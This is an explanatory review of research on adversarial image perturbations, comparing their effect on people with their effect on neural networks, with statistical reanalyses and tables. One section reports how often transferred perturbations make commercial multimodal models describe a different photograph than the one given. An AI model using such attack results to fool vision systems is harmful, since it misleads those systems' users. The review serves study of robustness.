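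The range of 140 to 950 trials is more worrying because Elsayed and colleagues describe no rule for when to stop. If there is no real effect, a team that analyses its data after each fifth of the planned trials and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will still find one about 14% of the time. Inviting people back because they had shown a strong effect would also bias the average. Nothing in the paper suggests that Elsayed and colleagues did either, but a reader cannot rule it out.

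Stopping early is still unlikely to explain the whole result. For the three pairs of classes combined, the p-value was about 0.01 even under the least favorable assumption about people who completed several pairs. Checking the data five times could raise the chance of such a result to at most 5%, and under more realistic assumptions the chance would be far lower.

The team removed photographs with obvious color cues before showing any to participants. This affected clean, adversarial and flipped pictures alike, so it should not create a difference between them. But it could make the difference larger than it would be for ordinary photographs, where a cue such as a green lawn can help people recognize a dog even when its face has been perturbed.

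The researchers split response times into thirds, but they had many other options, such as using halves or quarters, or leaving the times undivided. The smallest of the four p-values for these comparisons on the team's slides was 0.05. If response time and bias were unrelated, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.05 or lower about 19% of the time.

The choice that mattered most was whether to analyse trials or people. For cats and dogs, analysing trials gives p < 0.001, while a sign test across people gives p = 0.18. Elsayed and colleagues published the counts needed for the sign test. The counts and significance levels are the same in the earlier version and the conference paper, but the title changed from "Human and Computer Vision" to "Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans", which narrowed the claim.

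### One-tailed tests, exclusions and many comparisons in 2023

Veerabadran and colleagues used one-tailed tests for Experiment 1, their reanalysis of the laboratory data, and for the cat and dog task without a time limit. The choice made no practical difference in Experiment 1. For the cat and dog task, the published t of 3.19 gives a one-tailed p of about 0.0012, slightly above the printed "p < 0.001", and a two-tailed p of about 0.0025. Neither the discrepancy with the printed value nor the choice of a one-tailed test matters here.

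In the online experiments, the software ended a session when a participant failed too many catch trials, so nobody could choose whom to exclude based on their other answers. The rule could still raise the average shift by removing people who misread the question and chose the *less* cat-like picture throughout. Those people would fail the catch trials and also pull the measured shift below 50%. Excluding them is reasonable because their answers mean the opposite of what the analysis assumes.

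Because Experiment 4 allowed one failure, a person who guessed throughout had a 9 in 256 chance of staying in, instead of 1 in 256. The looser rule keeps in more people who guess, which would make the effect in Experiment 4 look smaller.

The article also contains a large number of tests. It compares three experiments at four perturbation sizes, tests twelve class conditions separately, and adds correlations and checks on the images. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For the shifts at ε = 2, the published t-values imply the following:

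| Experiment | Uncorrected p | Published corrected p | Number of tests the result could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | about 110 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | < 0.001 | about 540 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.002 | about 80 |

The published p-values are consistent with a correction for four tests, one for each perturbation size. Correcting for all twelve combinations of experiment and size would raise the largest of the three to about 0.007. The shifts averaged over all sizes would remain significant even after a correction for a million tests.

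The results also do not appear to depend on one choice in how the images were made. As in 2018, the team blurred the outer parts of each image before the networks processed it, but they did not find that this reliably made the effect on people much stronger.

The shuffling analysis protects less against this, because it checks only the final calculation. If a team had tried ten calculations and kept the best, shuffling the data for that one would not account for the other nine. To account for them, the team would have to repeat the whole search on each shuffled data set.

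The data may have influenced the choice of classes for Experiment 4. Every pair in that experiment set an animal against an object, whereas an early version used cats and dogs and found an unreliable shift. The pairing may have seemed natural anyway, because the categories came from an existing list that balances natural and human-made things. A dated plan would show whether the team chose these pairs before or after the cat and dog result.

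The other is the explanation for why people preferred the self-attention perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues noticed by eye that these perturbations followed edges in the photographs, then devised a measure of edges. That measure depends on settings such as how much to smooth the perturbation and how strong a line must be to count. Looking for patterns this way is normal in research, but the correlation of 0.16 between edges and people's choices needs to be tested on new pictures with the settings fixed beforehand.

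### Twelve conditions out of twelve

Experiments 2 to 4 had four class conditions each, and people's choices moved in the predicted direction in all twelve. If the perturbations had no effect, each condition would be as likely to fall below 50% as above it. If the conditions were also independent, the probability that all twelve would fall above is

(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, even if the early cat and dog version is added as a thirteenth condition and counted as a failure. The probability of at least twelve successes in thirteen by chance is 14/8,192, or about 1 in 585.

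The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the results are independent. Each class within an experiment had its own participants, but the experiments shared some classes and photographs. In the extreme case that all four conditions of an experiment always fell on the same side of 50%, there would be only three independent results, and all three would fall above 50% by chance one time in eight.

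Counting directions also discards information, because every condition was significantly above chance on its own. If there were no effect, each condition would have a 2.5% probability of being significant in the predicted direction. The probability of this happening in all four conditions of Experiment 4 alone would be 1 in 2.56 million, if the conditions are independent.

Agreement between conditions cannot rule out a shared artefact, a flaw that pushes all their results the same way. A preference for sharper pictures would lift all four conditions of Experiment 2 above 50%, along with any similar conditions added to it. A preference for distorted pictures could have the same effect in Experiment 3, although the team's own check is evidence against this.

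Eight of the twelve conditions could in principle agree for reasons unrelated to the target class. The four in Experiment 4 are better evidence, but they may all depend on the same coarse cue that separates animals from objects.

Because participants' answers are public, outsiders can check the calculations, try stricter statistical models and look at each class separately at ε = 2. Only new experiments can show what participants would choose if the two versions were equally sharp, or if the pair were cat and dog.

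### How much would preregistration add?

It would add least to the main result of Gaziv and colleagues, who used robust networks. They required answers from at least two people for each picture and corrected for inattention. To estimate how often someone answered at random, they mixed in ten trials that showed a plain circle or triangle. In the usual form of this correction,

observed rate = (1 − L) × attentive rate + L × chance rate,

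where L is the share of random answers. With nine options and L = 10%, an observed 55% becomes 60%. A 5-point correction is as large as the entire shift in some of the experiments on subtle perturbations. It makes little difference here, because people chose the target class about 60% of the time and guessing would give only 11%.

The most important choice in Zhou and Firestone's analysis was how to summarise agreement. They counted people who matched the network more often than chance, reasoning that attention and motivation affect raw accuracy. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post from the following month, applied a stricter rule to their public data, counting a person only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above chance. In Experiment 1, this raised the minimum number of matches from 25 to 32 out of 48 pictures. The share of people who counted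 as agreeing fell from 98% to 81.2%, and the share of pictures from 94% to 85.4%.

Both counts are valid, but the stricter one misses people whose agreement is real but modest. The average agreement in that experiment was 74% under either rule. A preregistration would have shown that the researchers chose their measure before seeing the results. Because the data were open, others could find out how much this choice mattered. Exclusions are a smaller concern. Zhou and Firestone removed 205 of 1,800 people for submitting incomplete data or answering very quickly, and report that every pattern remained significant with them included.

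Dujmović and colleagues had little freedom in their statistics. They calculated the sample size, used two-tailed tests and removed only two people for answering too fast. They had more freedom in choosing the labels and pictures. In Experiment 1, they used their own judgment to pick wrong labels that shared visible features with each picture. In Experiment 5, they based such labels on suggestions from 20 people, but the first author also removed pictures that looked like real examples of their category. Both choices could lower the agreement between people and networks, and they expected low agreement. A preregistration would help only if it contained the labels and pictures, or a rule for choosing them that left no room for judgment.

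Fixing the analyses in advance would add little to the evidence from Veerabadran and colleagues that a shift exists. It would do more to make the estimate of the shift's size credible, because that estimate depends on the choice of classes, and it would help the explanation based on edges most.

The 2018 study would have gained the most from a plan fixed in advance. A useful plan would have included the number of trials, the treatment of missed deadlines, a main test that compares people instead of trials, and a safer baseline than 50% for pictures that belonged to neither class.

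## How do the human shifts compare with the failures of networks on the same images?

A stricter analysis plan might have moved the human estimates by a few percentage points. The same images changed neural networks' answers by tens of points. The exact ratio depends on the network, images and task. The fairest comparison uses held-out networks because, like the participants, they played no part in making the perturbations. It also gives networks and people the same control and, where possible, the same question.

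### Naming the 2018 pictures

Elsayed and colleagues tested two held-out networks, ResNet V2 50 and Inception V3, on the pictures from their laboratory experiment. The table shows how often each network named the pictures correctly.

| Pair | Network | Flipped | Adversarial | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | ResNet V2 50 | 93% | 8.7% | 84 |
| Cat and dog | Inception V3 | 95% | 6.0% | 89 |
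| Spider and snake | ResNet V2 50 | 91% | 9.4% | 82 |
| Spider and snake | Inception V3 | 92% | 6.9% | 85 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | ResNet V2 50 | 85% | 13% | 72 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | Inception V3 | 94% | 17% | 77 |

The networks lost 72 to 89 points between flipped and adversarial pictures, while people in the laboratory lost 4 to 9. If the human drop was about 6.5 points, the middle of that interval, the networks' drop was 11 to 14 times as large. The robust Inception network did no better than the other network on cats, dogs, spiders and snakes.

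The ten networks used to make the pictures did even worse than people. They named 73% to 97% of the flipped pictures correctly but none of the adversarial ones. The score of zero was guaranteed, because the team kept an adversarial picture only if it fooled all ten networks.

The task also differed slightly, because people had to choose between broccoli and cabbage, while a network could name something else. ResNet V2 50 gave the right answer on 13% of the adversarial vegetable pictures and the target class on 57%, so it named neither vegetable on the other 30%. If it had been limited to the two options and had got all of those right, its accuracy would have been 43% and its drop at least 42 points. The same calculation gives a drop of at least 68 points for every other row of the table. The smallest possible drop in a strict two-way choice is therefore still more than six times the human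 one.

The pictures that belonged to neither class are harder to compare. A network almost never labels an ordinary airplane "dog", so nearly every "dog" answer after the perturbation counts as an effect. People who can choose only "cat" or "dog" answer "dog" half the time even without the perturbation. The networks' success rate therefore isn't directly comparable to the percentage of people who chose the target, because the baselines differ.

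### The same two-way choice at ε = 2

The 2023 study allows a closer comparison, because Veerabadran and colleagues gave a held-out network the same kind of two-way choice as the people in Experiment 4. At ε = 2, the network's choices matched the perturbation on 85.3% of trials, compared with 52% for people.

The 85.3% is a preference rate, not an error rate. A network prefers one omelette as the more sheep-like if it gives that version even a slightly higher score for "sheep", and it may still classify both as omelettes. The paired task therefore makes a weak influence easier to detect in networks, as it does in people.

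Percentages can mislead when one is near 50% and the other is much higher, because going from 90% to 95% takes a larger change in the evidence than going from 50% to 55%. Signal detection theory corrects for this with the sensitivity measure d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which expresses the difference between the two versions in units of noise. For a choice between two pictures,

d′ = √2 × z(p),

where p is the proportion of choices that agree with the perturbation. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

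| | Agrees with the perturbation | Points above chance | z(p) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out network | 85.3% | 35.3 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| People | 52% | 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Ratio of network to people | | 18 | 21 | 21 |

The ratio is near 20 by either measure because d′ rises almost linearly near 50%, by about 0.035 per percentage point. Continuing that line to 85.3% would give a d′ of 1.25, not far below the actual 1.48. If the network had scored 99%, it would have been about 25 times as far above chance as people, but its d′ would have been 46 times theirs.

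The main source of uncertainty is the human figure, whose 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.1 points above chance. This puts the ratio of network to human points anywhere from 11 to 41. Even at ε = 16 in Experiment 3, the human shift was 7 to 10 points, less than a third of the network's 35 points at one-eighth of that perturbation size.

The choice of measure matters more when people name single pictures. In the cat and dog task without a time limit, people's errors rose by 4.6 percentage points (from 8.9% to 13.5%), compared with 84 points for ResNet V2 50 in the 2018 tests, a ratio of 18. In units of z, the human change is 0.24 and the network's is 2.84, a ratio of about 12. Percentage points understate the influence on people because their error rates stayed low, where a stronger influence is needed to produce each extra error.

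### Choice of images and networks

The 2018 rule for keeping pictures probably made the held-out networks look more fragile than they would on unselected pictures, because a perturbation that fools ten networks is more likely to fool an eleventh. Elsayed and colleagues do not report how many pictures they discarded, but selection alone would have to be extreme to explain the gap. Even if none of the discarded pictures would have fooled the held-out networks, the team would have had to discard seven of every eight pictures to reduce the smallest network drop from 72 points to 9, the top of the human interval. They would have had to discard even more if people would respond less strongly to the discarded pictures. The methods section of the 2023 article describes no such filter, so the 85.3% probably does not have this problem.

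Selecting images that a network got wrong distorts the comparison much more. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), researchers attacked a robust network with 10,000 small photographs and showed people the 2,629 that it got wrong. The paper estimates that people would name 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked photographs correctly if they made no mistakes on the ones the network got right, which implies that they recognised about 64% of the selected photographs. People therefore lead the network by about 64 points on the selected photographs, where the network scores zero by definition, but by only 17 points on the full set (90.5% to 73.7%).

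A network used to compute a perturbation also has a disadvantage that no person has faced, because the perturbation is fitted to that particular network. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because individuals are so difficult to target in an experiment. Their results with robust networks show that targeting can matter. A network's answers matched people's about half the time, which is chance, on generated pictures that targeted it, and between 65% and 72% of the time on pictures made to divide other networks.

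Held-out networks only partly solve this problem. The ten networks from 2018 included other versions of both ResNet V2 50 and Inception V3, and all twelve had trained on ImageNet. The photographs also came from the ImageNet training set, so the held-out networks had probably trained on the unaltered originals. Perturbations transfer more easily between networks this similar than from a network to a person. The gap between people and networks therefore reflects both how well people resist perturbations and how little they resemble the networks used to compute them. Separating the two would require a perturbation computed for a particular person's visual system.

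### Could inattention hide a larger human effect?

Random answers pull the human rate towards 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues call this a minor factor, and the usual correction for inattention, with a chance rate of 50%, supports them. Suppose attentive people are as sensitive as the held-out network and agree on 85.3% of trials. To bring the observed rate down to 52%, they would have to guess on

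(85.3 − 52) / (85.3 − 50) ≈ 94%

of all trials. Someone who guesses that often gets an easy catch trial right about 53% of the time. Experiment 4 allowed one mistake in eight catch trials, and such a person would meet that standard only about 5% of the time. The team would have needed almost 8,000 recruits like this to end up with the 389 people it analysed.

A more realistic amount of inattention makes little difference. If people guessed on 20% of trials, the rate on the trials they paid attention to would be 52.5%. Even if they guessed on half of all trials, it would be only 54%, and 63% of people who guessed that often would have failed the catch trials.

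However, catch trials don't measure how hard people tried on the difficult pairs. A participant could answer the easy catch trials carefully and guess when two omelettes looked the same. But if people looked at both omelettes and saw no reason to choose either, their guesses reflect low sensitivity, which the experiment was designed to measure. Guesses would hide a larger effect only if people gave up before looking properly.

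Noise in people's decisions also affects the comparison, because a person may choose differently from one viewing of a pair to the next, while a network normally gives the same answer every time. A majority vote among many people would remove most of that noise. If the perturbation shifted people's choices by exactly 2 percentage points on every pair, about 690 independent voters would be enough for the majority's choice to match the perturbation's direction on 85% of pairs, as the network's did.

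The shift surely differs between real pairs. If it varies with a standard deviation of 10 points around the average of 2, some pairs push people in the opposite direction, and even a majority of an unlimited number of voters would agree with the perturbation on only 58% of pairs. With about 24 judgments per pair, the 2023 data are too noisy to show how much the shift really varies. The 52% describes how much the perturbation influences one person's choice, so people as a group could lean the same way as the network much more often than that.

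### Possible reasons for the remaining gap

Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences between people and networks that might explain the rest of the gap. Most of the studies they cite changed a network and found that it became harder to fool, which does not prove that people resist perturbations for the same reason.

One proposal is that networks learn an incomplete set of visual patterns because even millions of labelled photographs are a poor substitute for growing up in the world. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the share of successful attacks by about 3 points on average, so going from the smallest data set to the largest would lower it by only about 13 points. A tenfold increase in model size also lowered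 it by about 13 points on average. Some models trained on carefully chosen images did better than others trained on far more.

The number of images alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. A person who took in ten separate images every waking second for 20 years would see about 4 billion, fewer than the largest of those data sets. Human experience also includes movement, touch and objects seen from all sides, which could still matter. The study tests small perturbations only indirectly, because its attacks made visible changes, such as colored masks over the picture. Six people viewed the masked pictures with no time limit and ten possible answers. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every mask strength.

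People also use vision for many purposes, such as walking and grasping, while the networks in these experiments learned only to classify. Veerabadran and colleagues cite work in which networks trained on several tasks at once became more robust on each of them.

Another possible reason is that people see a scene as separate solid objects in front of a background. A standard classifier represents depth and the boundaries between objects only indirectly, if at all. A pattern of fine lines across an omelette and its plate may matter less to a viewer who sees them as two things, but none of the human experiments tested this.

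The last proposal is that feedback connections protect people. The 2018 networks lacked these connections, which far outnumber forward ones in the visual cortex. Brief, masked displays limit feedback, yet people's accuracy under these conditions still fell by less than a tenth as much as the networks' did. This suggests that feedback is at most part of the explanation, unless a good deal of it survived the brief display.

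Limited eyesight probably also contributes to the gap between people and networks. Elsayed and colleagues point out that a perturbation cannot affect people through detail too fine for them to see. This could explain more of the gap at ε = 2 than at ε = 16, where many people can see the changes but their choices still shift by only a few points.

### How fragile are current networks?

The networks in the 2018 and 2023 experiments are old by the standards of the field, but standard networks without a defence are still easy to fool. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), two undefended face-recognition networks recognised about 95% of unaltered faces and none of the faces attacked with an ε of about 8.

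Robust networks do much better. The four classifiers Reznik and colleagues used are among the strongest available for ImageNet. The table gives their accuracy on the same 1,000 photographs before and after a standard set of attacks at ε = 4.

| Robust network | Clean images | Attacked images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 29 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 25 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 19 |
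| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 17 |

*VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and standard networks, found a wider range. Its robust ImageNet networks kept between 26% and 64% accuracy at ε = 4. On unaltered photographs, they were 8.5 to 20 percentage points less accurate than standard networks of the same design.

These drops are not comparable with the human shifts, because the attacks target each network directly while the human experiments measured transfer. A robust network would probably lose less on images made to fool other networks.

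The October 2026 version of *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports how often perturbations computed on other networks succeeded against current commercial multimodal models, which process images and text together. Each perturbation was meant to make the model describe a different photograph from the one it received. The table gives the success rates of the paper's own attack on 100 pairs of photographs.

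| Model | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

In the paper's main comparison at ε = 16, the attack succeeded on GPT-6 Astra in 60% of tests, on GPT-6.1 Sol in 61% and on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97%. Results differed between the two sets of tests by 8 points for GPT-6 Astra and 18 points for GPT-6 Luna, so small differences between models mean little. A larger test of 1,000 pairs gave somewhat lower rates for most models, including 53% for GPT-6 Astra.

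Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. At ε = 16, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o and at least 96% of the time on GPT-5, well above its rates on the GPT-6 models. But its success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A different model judged the older systems' answers, which may explain part of these changes.

This measure of success is also looser than counting wrong labels. GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether each description resembled the target photograph closely enough, and a partial resemblance could count. When the description had to match every keyword that people had chosen for the target photograph, the success rates in the main comparison fell to 20% for GPT-6 Astra, 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Accidental matches explain little of the success under the looser standard, because the weakest attacks in the same comparison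 succeeded at most 3% of the time on these three models.

These rates have no human equivalent, because nobody asked the participants in that study to describe the pictures. The closest human evidence is the 2023 naming task at ε = 16, but the perturbations in those pictures were made by a different method for a different task.

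## Why do perturbations from robust networks change what people see far more?

The perturbations in the 2018 and 2023 experiments moved people's answers by a few percentage points. Gaziv and colleagues computed theirs on robust networks, and about 90% of people's reports no longer named the original category. When the perturbation had a target class, about 60% of reports named it.

### Nine possible answers

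The photographs showed dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs or insects. Some perturbations only pushed a network away from the right category, while others pushed it towards one of the eight wrong ones. Each perturbation came from a single ResNet-50, either the standard version or one of three robust versions.

The 119 participants worked online through Mechanical Turk. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen instead of a masking pattern. Nine labels then appeared in a ring, in a new order each time, and participants chose one without a time limit. A session contained 100 main trials. Each picture received at least two answers. Two answers are too few to judge a single picture but enough to contribute to an average over many.

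The table gives the results for perturbations with a total size of 30, a measure explained below.

| Change to the photograph | Answers that miss the original category | Answers that name the target class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | about 1.5% (estimate) |
| Random noise | 13.4% | no target |
| Perturbation from the standard network | very weak effect | no effect |
| Blend with a photograph of the target class | not reported | no effect |
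| Perturbation from the best robust network | about 90% | about 60% |

The 1.5% figure comes from assuming that mistakes on clean pictures spread evenly over the eight wrong labels. It is a better baseline than the 11% expected from guessing, because people who see a clear dog seldom guess. If the perturbation had only made the dog unrecognisable, the 90% of answers that missed the dog would have spread over the other eight labels, at about 11% each. Since 60% named the target, the perturbation must have added something that resembled the target.

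The results for random noise and the standard network are less precise than the paper's word for them, "stable", may suggest. According to the supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the error rates for clean and noisy pictures have standard errors of 2.6 and 3.0 points. If the two are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. The paper shows the standard network's effect only as a curve, but its public repository of the same title contains the pictures and anonymised answers, so others can calculate that effect and its uncertainty.

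### Are the perturbations simply larger?

The budget of 30 limits the total change to a picture (its ℓ2 norm), while ε limits each pixel value. If a perturbation changes every value by the full ε, its total change, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, is

(ε / 255) × √(number of values).

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. The formula gives the largest total that each ε allows, so a perturbation that changes some values by less than ε has a smaller total.

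| Perturbation | Typical change per value, at most | Total change, at most |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 2, smallest in the 2023 online experiments | 2 levels | 3 |
| ε = 16, largest in those experiments | 16 levels | 24 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 20 levels | 30 |
| ε = 32, laboratory experiment of 2018 | 32 levels | 49 |

The totals in the table apply to one picture size. Some of the 2023 pictures were 384 by 384 pixels, and at that size ε = 16 allows a total of 42. The change per value does not depend on picture size, so that column is safer for comparing studies.

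By either measure, the 2018 perturbations could be larger than those from the robust network. The 2018 photographs also had less contrast, so the limit on the perturbations was 18% of the photographs' compressed range, while the robust network's typical change was 8% of the full range. Yet errors rose by only 4 to 9 points in the 2018 laboratory experiment and by nearly 80 points in the robust-network experiment, even though the laboratory pictures were shown more briefly and followed by a mask.

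The difference therefore comes from which pixels change and in which direction, not from the size of the change. The blended pictures also show this. Two photographs in this collection are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 moves a dog photograph roughly 23% of the way towards a cat photograph. The result is a dog with a faint cat laid over it, and people still answered "dog". The robust network's perturbation uses the same budget for the changes that most affect the answer.

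### What robust training does to a perturbation

In ordinary training, a computer adjusts a network's internal weights to reduce its errors on labelled photographs. In adversarial training, it first perturbs each photograph to make the current network as wrong as possible within a size limit. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on these perturbed versions. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* writes the goal as

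minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where x is a photograph, y its label, δ a perturbation within the limit, θ the weights of the network f, and L a measure of its error.

A linear example shows why this changes the perturbations. Suppose a program decides between "cat" and "dog" by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. A perturbation with a total size of b can change the score by up to

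b × √(w₁² + w₂² + …),

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights. It achieves this maximum by changing each value in proportion to its weight. Tiny differences spread over thousands of pixels can separate cats from dogs reliably in ordinary photographs. But if a typical cat and a typical dog lie less than 2b apart along that pattern, perturbations of size b can move both to the dividing line, and the pattern is useless under attack. Adversarial training therefore favors larger differences, such as the shape of an ear or a muzzle. Real networks are not linear, but the training puts similar pressure on them. To change a robust network's answer, a perturbation has to alter the larger differences, and people can see those too.

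The effect also depends on the perturbation limit used in training. Gaziv and colleagues trained robust networks with limits of 1, 3 and 10, and a limit of 3 produced the perturbations that disrupted people most. A limit of 1 produced weaker effects, as did a limit of 10 when the aim was only to disrupt. A budget of 30 is ten times the limit used to train the best network, so that network's output changes easily at that size.

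For a fair comparison with people, the team also tested a second robust network with the same design and training but a different random starting point. People needed a perturbation about twice as large as this network did to be disrupted at the same rate. This factor of two is a ratio of perturbation sizes, so it is not comparable with the earlier ratios of about 20, which compare percentage points at a fixed perturbation size.

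Recordings from monkeys fit this explanation. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 as models of neurons in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Both predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter photographs so that chosen neurons would fire more or less, in steps. The intended steps correlated with the actual firing at 0.86 for the robust model and 0.47 for the standard one in one monkey, and at 0.71 and 0.31 in a second. Judging by eye, the robust model mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one changed textures such as hair and fur. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (2026) likewise reported that models that control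 neurons poorly tend to produce very fine-grained changes, which affect neurons less.

A strong effect on neurons need not change what anyone reports seeing. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a robust ResNet-50 to raise the activity of selected groups of neurons in three monkeys. Activity typically rose by 2.7 times the standard deviation of the neurons' responses to ordinary photographs, which was less than the model predicted. The perturbations looked nearly invisible to the researchers, but the experiment did not test what the monkeys perceived.

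### Do these pictures fool people?

Closing two small gaps can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. The change covers few pixels, but a reader who then answers "8" has read the page correctly. A perturbation that gives a dog a cat's eyes and muzzle may work the same way, but the rule Elsayed and colleagues used would still count "cat" as an error.

Gaziv and colleagues treat the effect as a weakness in human vision. They had reasoned that if robust networks resemble people and still have such weak points, people must have undiscovered "bugs" of the same kind. The other interpretation is that the perturbed picture shows something of the target class, and people report it correctly.

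Most of the evidence supports the second interpretation. In a follow-up with a budget of 20, disruption rates stayed much the same for displays of 100 to 800 milliseconds. People usually correct a misperception when they get a better look, although 800 milliseconds is still a short time to study a picture.

The perturbations also worked on pure random noise, where people named the target class 70% of the time. Noise contains no object to distort, so the perturbation itself must have depicted the target well enough for people to choose it from nine options. The rates were 51% for other photographs of the same nine categories and 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. One limitation of the noise result is that the perturbed images often looked unconvincing for some target classes.

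Researchers can also aim such a perturbation at the correct class. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) did this with photographs from 16 animal categories in *L-WISE*, a follow-up that shares two researchers with the 2023 study. People named the animals more accurately as the perturbation grew. Common methods for improving lighting and contrast did not help, even though they changed the pictures more, with average total changes between 26 and 106.

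Talbot and colleagues then taught beginners to recognise moth species, skin lesions and abnormal colon tissue. One group began with easier, enhanced pictures, and the enhancement faded as training went on. On new, unaltered pictures, this group's margin above chance accuracy was 33% to 72% larger than a control group's. In one moth species, the perturbation enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. If beginners learn to look for exaggerated spots and then find the real ones, the network has detected a feature that belongs to the species. Choosing easier pictures also contributed to the gain, so it does not measure the effect of the enhancement alone.

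### When the label no longer fits

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* applies this argument to how researchers score networks. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, a network that answers "dog" is marked wrong even though it describes the picture correctly.

The human test behind this argument used the 2,629 small photographs, perturbed with ε = 8, that a robust network got wrong. Three members of the research team classified them at home or in the office over several days, choosing among ten categories and marking their confidence as low or high. They then classified the clean versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed photographs, and each person's was at least 21% lower. The multimodal model GPT-4 classified 44% of the perturbed photographs correctly.

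*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* counts a picture as valid if at least two of these four judges named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures count as invalid. In 39% of those, or about 280 pictures, most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. In most of the rest, the judges could not identify anything. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

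The roughly 280 shared errors are the closest match to the targeted effect in the nine-category experiment. The judges had no time limit, so hasty misperception is unlikely. But they were few, they worked on the project, and they knew that the pictures had been attacked. The test also had no flipped control or random noise. In a tiny photograph, a cat and a dog may differ so little that moderate damage makes people confuse them, and the network may confuse the same pairs. Some of the shared errors could come from this damage rather than from new dog-like features.

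### Whether the two effects belong on one scale

If robust perturbations depict the target class, the 60% mainly measures how well a network can produce a recognisable cat within a limited perturbation size. The 2-point shift at ε = 2 measures an influence that most participants could not identify, in pictures that still looked like omelettes. The first figure is about 30 times the second, but this would not mean that people are 30 times as easy to fool.

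The two effects could still be weak and strong forms of the same thing. Every perturbation might add some evidence for the target class, with those from robust networks adding far more per unit of change. The effect of robust perturbations shrinks as they get smaller. People began to name the target on more than 10% of trials at a budget of about 9, or 6 levels per value, which is within the range of the 2023 online experiments. Even at similar sizes, the nine-answer task and the paired choices measure different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

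An experiment could settle much of this by giving people the same paired choice with both kinds of perturbation at ε = 2. If the robust version shifted choices by 10 percentage points and the standard version by 2, while neither looked like the target, the two effects could be compared on one scale. The experiment should also let people view each picture for as long as they like and describe it in their own words, to find the perturbation size at which the label no longer fits the picture.

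### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

The strong effect on people might suggest that robust networks place category boundaries where people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with pictures designed to expose differences.

The researchers used four robust networks, two at a time, and gave each network in a pair a different category, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one network confidently labelled the picture "lion" and the other "race car". It maximised the product of the two probabilities, which is high only if both are high. The generator had learned from photographs, so its pictures contained object-like forms. In earlier work, when both networks were robust, searches over individual pixels had often produced pictures that people could not recognise.

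The set contained 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories. Sixty participants each judged 168 pictures, so every picture received ten judgments. They chose between the two categories without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Predictor of one person's answer | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval |
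|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 47.3% to 55.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 46.7% to 54.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 45.3% to 53.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 44.5% to 52.4% |
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.0% to 86.8% | |

The figures for each network cover only pictures that targeted that network. The intervals allow for the choice of both participants and pictures, unlike the main tests of subtle perturbations. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people classified the same way. When participants were certain, the networks predicted 48% to 53% of their answers, while other people predicted about 93%.

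Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks being compared always gave opposite answers, so each participant's answer matched exactly one of them. The four percentages therefore have to average about 50%, but the design didn't force each one to be near 50%. If one network had shared people's preferences, it would have matched most of their answers, and the networks compared with it would have fallen below 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated this case, the matching network predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers.

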